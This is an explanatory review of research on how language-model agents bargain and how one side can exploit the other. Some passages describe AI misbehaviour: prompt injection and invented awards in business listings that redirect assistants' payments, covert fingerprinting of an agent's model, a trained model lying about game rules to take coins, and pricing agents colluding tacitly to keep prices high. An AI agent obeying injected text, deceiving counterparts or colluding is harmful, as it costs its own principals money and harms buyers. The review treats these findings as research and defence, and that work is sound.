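Cosentino and colleagues looked for the problem in the individual offers. They measured how far each new offer moves towards what the agent believes its counterpart wants:

concession = sum over terms of max(0, d × Δ)

Here Δ is the change in the agent's own offer on a term, as a fraction of the range it may offer, and d is +1 or −1 depending on whether the agent believes the other side wants more or less. A separate measure shows whether the same offer also improves the agent's K most important terms:

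own gain = average over those K terms of s × Δ

where s is +1 if the agent itself wants more of the term and −1 if it wants less.

Suppose a seller that can ask between $25,000 and $55,000 lowers its price from $43,000 to $40,000. The concession is 0.1, because $3,000 is a tenth of the price range. If the seller's two most important terms are price and a low trade-in allowance, and the allowance doesn't change, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0) ÷ 2 = −0.05. If the same offer also cuts the allowance by $2,000, a fifth of the allowance's range, the seller gains more on the allowance than it gives up on price, and its own gain is (−0.1 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = +0.05.

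When an agent made a concession, its own gain was mostly near zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return. Sellers generally moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers held back what they thought the seller wanted. With DeepSeek-R1, buyers were accommodating too.

The own-gain measure counts only changes in the agent's own offer, so it undervalues an agent that gives something up now and gets something back in its counterpart's next offer. But the final contracts show little sign that sellers got anything back for their concessions. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Yet average prices differed by less than $1,000 between sellers that gave way on the model or the interior and sellers that didn't.

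In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the first price proposed predicted the agreed price well, but the weights the buyer and seller placed on price predicted it poorly. Psychologists call this influence of an initial number anchoring. It lets an agent do well by naming a good first price, regardless of what it knows about the other side.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with a template. Before every offer, each agent had to name something to give up, something to demand in return and a package that combined them. Among informed agents, the template did not bring contracts closer to efficiency, and failures rose from 13% to 20%, which could be chance. In one exchange, both agents proposed sensible packages, but neither had planned for the other's reply. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller responded by offering accessories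 on condition that the allowance went back to $5,000.

This is the best evidence so far that a correct model of a counterpart's preferences is not enough. Predicting the counterpart may still help, because an agent could see from the list what its counterpart wanted, but not how it would respond to a particular offer. The prompt also stressed the importance of making a deal, which may have encouraged sellers to give way. Both models date from 2025.

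Newer models have a similar weakness in negotiations over several terms. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that agents nearly always reach a contract, usually within three to seven rounds, but miss many trades that would benefit both sides. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score on the benchmark, 42.3, compared with 35.6 for GPT-5.4 and 34.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three were far below the theoretical maximum.

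### Opening high and coming down slowly

When price is the only term, negotiators have no other terms to trade against it, and a simple routine can do well. In December 2026, Yale promoted an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations*, 2026). The description matches the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale. In that tournament, every pairing of models negotiated over the same 600 products, with at most ten rounds per negotiation. A deal could benefit both sides for 400 of the products, and the right result for the other 200 was no deal.

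The researchers describe each agent's style with a few measures, and the laptop negotiation can illustrate them. The seller, whose limit was $900, opened at $1,400, or 1.56 times its limit. Its next offer of $1,150 gave up half of the $500 between its price and its limit. The buyer, whose limit was $1,200, moved from $950 to $1,050, giving up 40% of the $250 between its offer and its limit. The researchers measure patience by the number of rounds before the negotiation ends.

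The most successful model opened far from its limit and then made measured concessions. It got both the largest share of the gains and the highest deal rate. A cautious model that conceded quickly had the lowest share and deal rate as a buyer. Stronger models got a similar share of the gains on cheap and expensive items. Weaker models did well only on expensive items, where the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits was wide enough to leave room for mistakes.

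Bergemann and colleagues see this as price discrimination, which means charging each customer according to what they will pay. Suppose the laptop seller starts at $1,400 and lowers its price by $50 a round. If buyers accept the first price they can afford, one with a limit of $1,200 will pay $1,200, and one with a limit of $1,000 will pay $1,000. The seller gets the most each buyer will pay without forecasting anything, because buyers reveal their limits when they accept. The routine works best against a buyer that does not predict it, since one that has recognised the pattern can wait for a lower price.

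The tournament cannot show how much of the winner's success came from prediction, because the researchers measured what agents did, not what they believed about each other. The five models also differ in many ways besides their bargaining style. All five received the same advice in their prompts, including to open aggressively, make smaller concessions over time and be ready to walk away, so the ranking partly reflects how well each model carried out a standard strategy.

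Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models. After training on examples of negotiations between copies of a model, the small models captured roughly double their previous share of the gains but closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a single strong opponent then restored the number of deals but reduced their share somewhat. Training on the examples also made the small models' shares vary less between cheap and expensive items, even against opponents they had not met in training. At least this part of bargaining skill, consistency across prices, does not depend on knowing the particular counterpart.

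### What patience explains

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) could measure patience more directly because they set it themselves. A buyer orders goods that cost the seller $30 each and resells them for $60 each. The two bargain over quantity and total payment for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether expected demand is about 80 units or about 40. Each side has a discount factor, known to both sides, that shrinks its profit with every round of delay. A $100 profit agreed in round three counts as $81 with a factor of 0.9 and $16 with a factor of 0.4.

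In theory, a patient agent gets most of the profit when its counterpart is impatient, because it loses less by refusing a poor offer and waiting. Across nine models that each played copies of themselves, buyers got 70.9% of the joint profit when their discount factor was 0.9 (more patient) and the seller's was 0.4 (less patient). They got 40.2% when the values were swapped. The theoretical shares are about 91% and 13%, so the models responded in the right direction but stayed too close to an equal split.

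Liang and Xu compared four factors: patience, the model's capability tier, the buyer's demand and who made the first offer. Together, these factors explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained portion. The experiment doesn't completely separate patience from prediction. Both agents always knew whether the other was impatient, so an agent could hold out because it expected an impatient counterpart to give in.

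Some direct evidence suggests that the agents did little to find out what kind of counterpart they faced. In theory, a seller should open with an offer that a high-demand buyer would accept and a low-demand buyer would counter. As sellers, the agents made opening offers that averaged 60.5 units, almost exactly halfway between the two levels of demand. High-demand buyers sometimes pretended to have low demand to get better terms, but they did this least when they were impatient, although the theory predicts they would do it most then.

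To test skill separately, Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its smaller relative GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the profit.

| Seller | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 37.9% |

The stronger model did better in both roles, but how much better depended on the opponent. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 as the buyer gained about 10 points against the weaker seller but only about 3 against the stronger one. When the two models negotiated with each other, the seller earned $931 if it was GPT-5.2 and $680 if it was GPT-5-mini.

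Liang and Xu attribute GPT-5.2's advantage to holding out. They base this on negotiations lasting 2.46 rounds on average when GPT-5.2 was the seller and 2.03 when GPT-5-mini was. The difference is less than half a round, and longer negotiations did not help every model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took more rounds than any other model when it played itself, yet it was the weakest seller against other developers' models. When Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 reason for longer before each move, it reached agreement sooner, but the split did not change detectably.

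Some of the benefit of a stronger model comes from avoiding bad contracts. The weakest tier of models accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although their prompt included an instruction not to. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. In most of these deals, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from the goods. A buyer can avoid that mistake by calculating its own expected revenue, whatever the seller is like.

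### Habits that models bring to every negotiation

Liang and Xu also paired three developers' flagship models in every combination, with 240 negotiations per combination. The table again shows the buyer's share of the profit, including when each model played itself.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
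| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

If each pair of models negotiates once in each direction, Gemini comes out ahead of GPT-5.2 and Qwen, and GPT-5.2 ahead of Qwen. Liang and Xu conclude that bargaining power depends on the counterpart. For example, they note that Gemini as a buyer got 66.7% from other developers' models but only 53.9% from a copy of itself.

The table suggests a simpler explanation. Gemini's 66.7% is an average over GPT-5.2 and Qwen as sellers, and Qwen gives a large share to every buyer. Qwen, as a buyer, got a larger share than Gemini from each seller. The average of the nine shares is 60.7%. Having Qwen as the seller adds about 18 points, whoever is buying, and having Gemini as the buyer adds about 2, whoever is selling. These figures predict that Gemini gets 81% when buying from Qwen, and it got 79%. The same method, with one number for each model as a seller and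 one for each as a buyer, comes within 3 points of all nine results.

In this experiment, a model's results depended mainly on its habits as a buyer and as a seller, with little sign that it adjusted to particular opponents. These habits show up in the models' offers and reasoning. Gemini's first offers claimed 82% to 92% of the profit for itself. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs, and Qwen as a seller tended to add a margin to its cost and respond passively. The calculation can't rule out that some models read their counterparts well, because a model that read every opponent equally well would produce the same pattern. Still, a firm could forecast the result of a new pairing fairly well from how each model had done against others, at least under the same prompts.

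An earlier experiment also found signs of a fixed style. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), four small OpenAI models negotiated a house sale with copies of themselves. The house was worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. The researchers varied which side had more bargaining power and compared the models with people. The models made offers at the extremes of the possible range and kept to them regardless of bargaining power or context, while people adapted smoothly to the situation.

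More recent models' results seem to depend more on the counterpart, but the model still matters most. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated online business for a year and bargained with suppliers that followed six behaviour templates. The share of the bargaining range that the buyer kept varied about four times as much between models (0.204) as between types of honest supplier (0.051). The ranking of the models changed with the supplier, in one case by thirteen places, but small differences in price can change a ranking a lot when scores are close.

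The benchmark also roughly tests whether agents learn about a supplier they deal with repeatedly. If they do, later purchases of the same item from that supplier should be cheaper. For 16 of the 18 models, repeat purchases cost more than they would have if the same prices had come in random order. The suppliers followed templates, so another company's agent might be harder or easier to learn about.

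### Instructions and tone

The person who writes a model's prompt may be able to change even its strong bargaining habits. MIT tested this in a competition of more than 180,000 negotiations, which MIT Sloan describes as inspired by Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Participants in over 40 countries wrote the agents' prompts, and each agent negotiated with the others over deals ranging from simple sales to contracts with several terms.

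Warmer agents had better outcomes, and aggressive ones more often ended without a deal, according to MIT Sloan. Many participants had expected a ruthless agent to win. The result need not conflict with the Yale tournament, where the model that conceded quickly did badly, because an agent can be friendly in its messages and firm about its price. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the paper on the MIT competition, treats warmth and dominance as separate qualities for this reason.

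An agent can use a warm tone without modeling its individual counterpart. It relies on how counterparts in general respond to friendliness, much as a player who pulls the 0.9 lever relies on what strangers usually do. This strategy could stop working if developers trained their agents to ignore tone.

Instructions mattered less in other experiments. In Project Deal, some people told their agents to negotiate hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set, and aggressive buyers did not pay detectably less. In Project Swap, Anthropic repeated the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the outcome more than the instructions did. Both markets used only Claude models, so they don't show how another developer's agents respond to an aggressive prompt.

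A firm can also state a level of patience in its agent's prompt that differs from its true patience. Liang and Xu found that when delay cost little, five of the nine models did better as buyers if their prompts understated their patience. For GPT-5-mini, the gain averaged about $234 a negotiation. As sellers, all nine models did best on average when the prompt stated their true patience. The counterpart could see the stated patience, so the gain may come from the counterpart's response as well as from a change in the agent's own behaviour. Liang and Xu picked the best setting after seeing the results, so a firm that had to choose in advance would probably gain less.

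In a final test, agents exchanged only numerical offers. The developers ranked in the same order, with Qwen's buyers getting the largest share and OpenAI's the smallest, so persuasive language cannot be the main source of these differences. The split did not detectably change for five of the nine models. But GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer against a copy of itself rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, which suggests that the messages had been costing it money.

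## What goes wrong when one side predicts better, and what might help

If GPT-5-mini's messages lose it money against a copy of itself, it might lose more against a counterpart that has practised against it thousands of times. GPT-5-mini could not practise in return if that counterpart ran on a private model. How serious this is depends on who can practise this way, how much it earns them and what the other side can do about it.

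### How one side gets ahead

The most direct way to predict the other side better is to rehearse. Anyone can download an open model or pay for access to a closed one, give it a seller's instructions and bargain with it as often as they like. Researchers have shown that rehearsal improves results in Go, a coin-splitting game and price negotiation.

A party that wants to rehearse has to know which model it will face. Companies' agents do not disclose this, as *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) notes, but their behaviour can reveal it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes one method that identifies the model behind an application from its answers to eight prepared prompts, and another that uses actions and timing to distinguish 14 models as they browse a website. According to *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a short record of actions is enough, and the visiting agent gets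 no sign that the website is identifying it. The website could then serve that model pages that mislead it or make it spend its owner's money on needless reasoning, though this last step is still conjecture.

A platform that hosts many negotiations has another advantage, a record of how each agent behaved. Shapira and colleagues showed that a record of 16 earlier games makes an agent's offers and acceptances easier to forecast. Nobody has yet shown that a platform could turn such forecasts into better deals. An agent can have correct information about its counterpart and still not profit from it, as happened to the sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations.

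Rehearsals and records both become less useful when the counterpart changes, so an agent whose developer seldom updates its model is easier to exploit. A consistent developer style could help an opponent predict even a model that nobody has studied, for example if Google's next model also defected in the final round. This too is conjecture, and the large changes between model generations make it less likely. Affonso notes that no current deployment framework tracks or guarantees stable behaviour across versions, so a company may not know when its agent has become easier to exploit.

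### A weak player that beats a champion

Go provides the clearest case of a strong player losing to a weaker one that had prepared for it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, with an adversary trained only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

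The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by exploiting a position that KataGo misjudges, in which a large ring of KataGo's stones is open to capture. It was not good at Go in general and lost to most amateurs. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of games.

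This weakens the case for general skill. In theory, ideal self-play reaches a minimax policy, but KataGo could beat professionals and still be far from one. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, so an attacker may not need access to the exact opponent if similar programs share its weakness.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to the program's training, after which the original adversary never won. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained that adversary further against the improved program and brought its win rate back to 92%, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence. They also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a newly trained one won 81% of games with less than 5% of the program's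 computing power. Rebuilding the program on a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either, although a novice can quickly learn to avoid the trap.

An agent in a real negotiation is harder to attack than KataGo in one way, because the attacker cannot copy its hidden instructions. But it may be easier to attack in another way, because it has to interpret free text as well as legal moves.

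### Training an agent to exploit a language model

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried a similar attack on language models. In their game, two players divide ten coins in each of several rounds. Each player's private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines who values the coins at 10 points each that round and who values them at 1. The players exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins. If together they ask for more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Each player averages 50 points a round if both always leave the coins to whoever values them more, and 27.5 if both always ask for all ten.

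The researchers trained a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 17 times as large. After roughly 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap between their scores widened. One of its tactics was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS should therefore ask for less, and GPT-OSS accepted the claim. A single training run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

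Training moved the small model's policy directly towards a best response, so the model gained the benefit of prediction without having to state a forecast or build an explicit model of its opponents. However, both targets ran at low reasoning effort, and a model that accepts the false claim that scissors beat rock might accept it from any opponent. Piche and colleagues did not test whether the trained model could exploit opponents it had not trained against.

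Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide such a test for price negotiation in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from a fixed seller running on the same Qwen model, then had it buy from GPT-5.4. The buyer's score is the share it keeps of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. A failed negotiation scores 0, and going over budget scores below 0.

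| Buyer | Score against the seller from training | Score against GPT-5.4 as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| Qwen after training | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Training raised Qwen's score by 0.75 against the familiar seller and by 0.68 against the unfamiliar one, so most of what it learned was general skill. Part of that skill was keeping its offers within its budget, which they had exceeded in about 10% of negotiations before training.

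Some of the gain seems specific to the familiar seller. Qwen's lead over GPT-5.4 as a buyer shrank from 0.36 to 0.23 when the seller changed from Qwen to GPT-5.4. Qwen's deal rate fell from 92% to 75%, while GPT-5.4's stayed at about 91%. The trained Qwen buyer had learned to open very low, and the Qwen seller tolerated this better than GPT-5.4 did. In one example, the buyer offered $10 for a product listed at $70 and eventually paid $30. The comparison can't show exactly how much of the gain was specific to the Qwen seller, because GPT-5.4 was a tougher seller for every buyer.

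An agent can also gain at others' expense without any rehearsal. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-party negotiation over a building project in which instructing one GPT-4 agent to be greedy could lead the more accommodating agents to concede more of its demands.

### Habits that a seller can use

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which assistant agents order meals or hire contractors for customers, and other agents represent the businesses. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, ranging from invented awards to prompt injection, where text imitating system instructions orders the assistant to choose that business.

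Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulator. Invented awards and claims of popularity also worked on the two small models. A business that could identify a customer's model could use these tricks only on customers with vulnerable models and appear honest to the rest, though Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

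Assistants running on all the models also favored the first offer they received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never choosing the third. Even Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted manipulation well, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business can exploit this habit without knowing which model it is dealing with, by answering faster than a competitor that has a better offer.

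These models are from 2024 and 2025. None of the agents learned from earlier deals, so businesses could not discover the assistants' habits for themselves, nor could the assistants correct those habits.

### Failed deals and unequal deals

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that unequal information leads to miscoordination and conflict. More capable models won't necessarily avoid bargaining failures of the kind Myerson and Satterthwaite described, because these come from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability.

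But better prediction by one side can prevent such failures. Suppose the laptop seller, whose limit is $900, can make one final demand, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $1,000 or $1,200. Demanding $1,000 gains the seller $100 for certain, while demanding $1,200 gains $300 half the time, or $150 on average. The seller therefore demands $1,200, and the deal fails half the time even though both sides could have gained from it. If the seller could predict the buyer's limit, it would demand that amount, every deal would succeed, and the seller would gain $200 on average.

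If instead only one buyer in four would pay $1,200, a seller that cannot tell buyers apart does best to demand $1,000, which leaves $200 for each buyer with the higher limit. A seller that can predict each buyer's limit takes that $200 as well. The number of deals stays the same, so prediction only moves money from buyers to the seller.

One-sided prediction can also help agents with a common goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment with two GPT-3.5 models, one trained on US rules for making way for emergency vehicles and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers move left instead of right. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. If one driver had recognised the other's rule and adapted to it, the path would have been clear.

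The main danger in a single deal is an unfair split of the gains. Over time, buyers who expect to lose may stop using agents, just as people avoid used cars when they can't trust the seller. Others may keep losing without knowing it. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices and did not notice.

### Sellers that hold prices up

When each side can predict the other, their deals might be fairer, but people outside those deals can be harmed. A seller that expects its rivals to match any price cut has little reason to make one. Economists call this tacit collusion when it keeps prices high without an agreement. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They did not rise where only one of the two had adopted the software.

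*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises a finding by Fish and colleagues that two sellers running on GPT-4 similarly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to collude.

Copies of one model might find this easier than rivals from different developers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested the idea with cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, all with reasoning off or at its minimum. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, and each could see the others' past prices. With costs of 1.00, the competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would earn the four sellers most together was 2.05. Lee measured collusion as

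(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (highest joint profit per seller − competitive profit)

so competitive profits score 0 and the highest joint profit scores 1. The table shows some of the combinations, with 20 runs of each.

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion score | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
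| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Mixing developers did not reliably lower prices. Gemini and Claude colluded more with each other than either did in a single-model market. Mixed markets scored 0.31 on average and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. The market with one seller per model scored 0.38 below the average of the four single-model markets. Lee calls this difference significant, but it is no longer significant after correcting for the seven comparisons he made (p = 0.117).

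The sellers also probably didn't hold prices up by predicting each other. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round and reduce each rival's to 0.08. Fear of retaliation could explain why few did so. But after round 30, Gemini lowered its price after only 22% of new undercuts and Claude after 18%, so immediate retaliation would have been rare. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices froze at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. Those sellers seem to have stopped adjusting, which hurt them as well as their customers.

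The same habit let some sellers profit from others. In mixed markets, DeepSeek generally earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Gemini kept its price high while its rivals charged slightly less and took its customers. Gemini also opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, so their opening prices were completely predictable.

### What each remedy would cost

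Disclosing which model an agent runs on would mostly help honest partners and small firms. A large platform may be able to identify the model anyway, so secrecy mainly hides it from parties that lack the tools to identify it. To be useful, disclosure would have to include the exact version, and even that would not reveal the agent's instructions. Disclosure also tells an exploiter which model to practice against, so it is more attractive when two agents share a goal than when they bargain over a price.

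Keeping an agent's instructions private takes little effort and limits how closely a counterpart's rehearsal can match the real negotiation. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer scored 0.77 against a seller with neutral instructions but only 0.12 when the seller's prompt told it to refuse nearly every offer. Much of that drop comes from the seller's firmness, because GPT-5.4's score as a buyer also fell, from 0.40 to about zero. Still, rehearsing only against the neutral seller gives a buyer no warning that it will face the stubborn one. Privacy depends on the agent not revealing its instructions, and Liu and colleagues found that existing models sometimes state their price limits outright. Private instructions also prevent a counterpart from checking an honest agent's promises.

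Randomising works best when the two sides' interests are opposed, as in matching pennies. In bargaining, it makes some deals fail that would have benefited both sides. Suppose the laptop buyer, who would pay up to $1,200, knows that the seller accepts any final offer of at least $920. The buyer offers $920, and the seller gains $20. If the seller instead drew its minimum at random between $900 and $1,200, the buyer's best offer would be $1,050. That offer would succeed half the time, and each side would gain $75 on average. If the seller visibly committed to refusing anything below $1,050, the deal would still go through and the seller would gain $150.

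Erratic behaviour does not by itself protect an agent. In Lee's markets, GPT's opening prices varied widely and it never stopped changing its prices, yet it earned the least.

Verified commitments would let an agent prove something about its policy or private information. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that disclosure can spread when agents can prove what they disclose. If sellers can prove the condition of their cars, the owner of the best car has a reason to do so. Buyers then think less of the cars whose owners stay silent, which gives the owner of the next-best car a reason to disclose, and so on. Agents could also reveal information only if they are guaranteed not to end up worse off for it. But these ideas need reliable ways to check what another company's agent knows or will do, which don't yet exist for language models with hidden prompts and weights. The same tools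 could also help sellers' agents commit to high prices.

Piche and colleagues tried to make exploitation unprofitable by training agents to reciprocate. Their method, Advantage Alignment, changes the signal that tells an agent which of its actions to repeat. In simplified form, the signal for an action is

A₁ + β × R × A₂

where A₁ is how much better than expected the action turned out for the agent, A₂ is the same for its counterpart, R sums up how well the agent has done in recent rounds, and β sets the weight of the added term. If the agent has been doing well, training reinforces actions that also help the counterpart. If it has been doing badly, training discourages them.

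The resulting agents behave much like tit-for-tat. A new agent trained to earn as much as possible against one of them learned to cooperate. Greedy agents still finished slightly ahead in the coin game, by 30.0 points a round to 26.2. Such reciprocal agents, unlike KataGo, lose little when an opponent learns their policy.

The training is not yet dependable. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. Developers also need to see the other agent's rewards during training, though not afterwards. Prompting alone, by telling a model to play tit-for-tat, was not enough in the two games that involved dividing items.

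Marketplaces can counter some of the agents' habits without changing the agents. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the stronger models showed little preference for businesses listed higher in search results, so a platform could probably weaken the advantage of answering first by holding offers and presenting them together, though customers would have to wait longer.

Developers can also test their agents against other companies' models before release, as Bergemann and colleagues did in their tournament. This could catch an agent that concedes too quickly or accepts invented awards as real. It would probably miss a weakness like KataGo's, which researchers found only by training an opponent to look for it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play left the weakness in place because an opponent that reasons the same way never looks for it.

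A more thorough test would train an attacker against the agent and repeat this after every update. That would be expensive, and none of the defences in Go stopped the next attacker. But after nine rounds of attack and defence, the Go program was harder to beat than the original when it searched more deeply. Developers may therefore be able to make an attack cost more than it would earn, even if they cannot rule it out.
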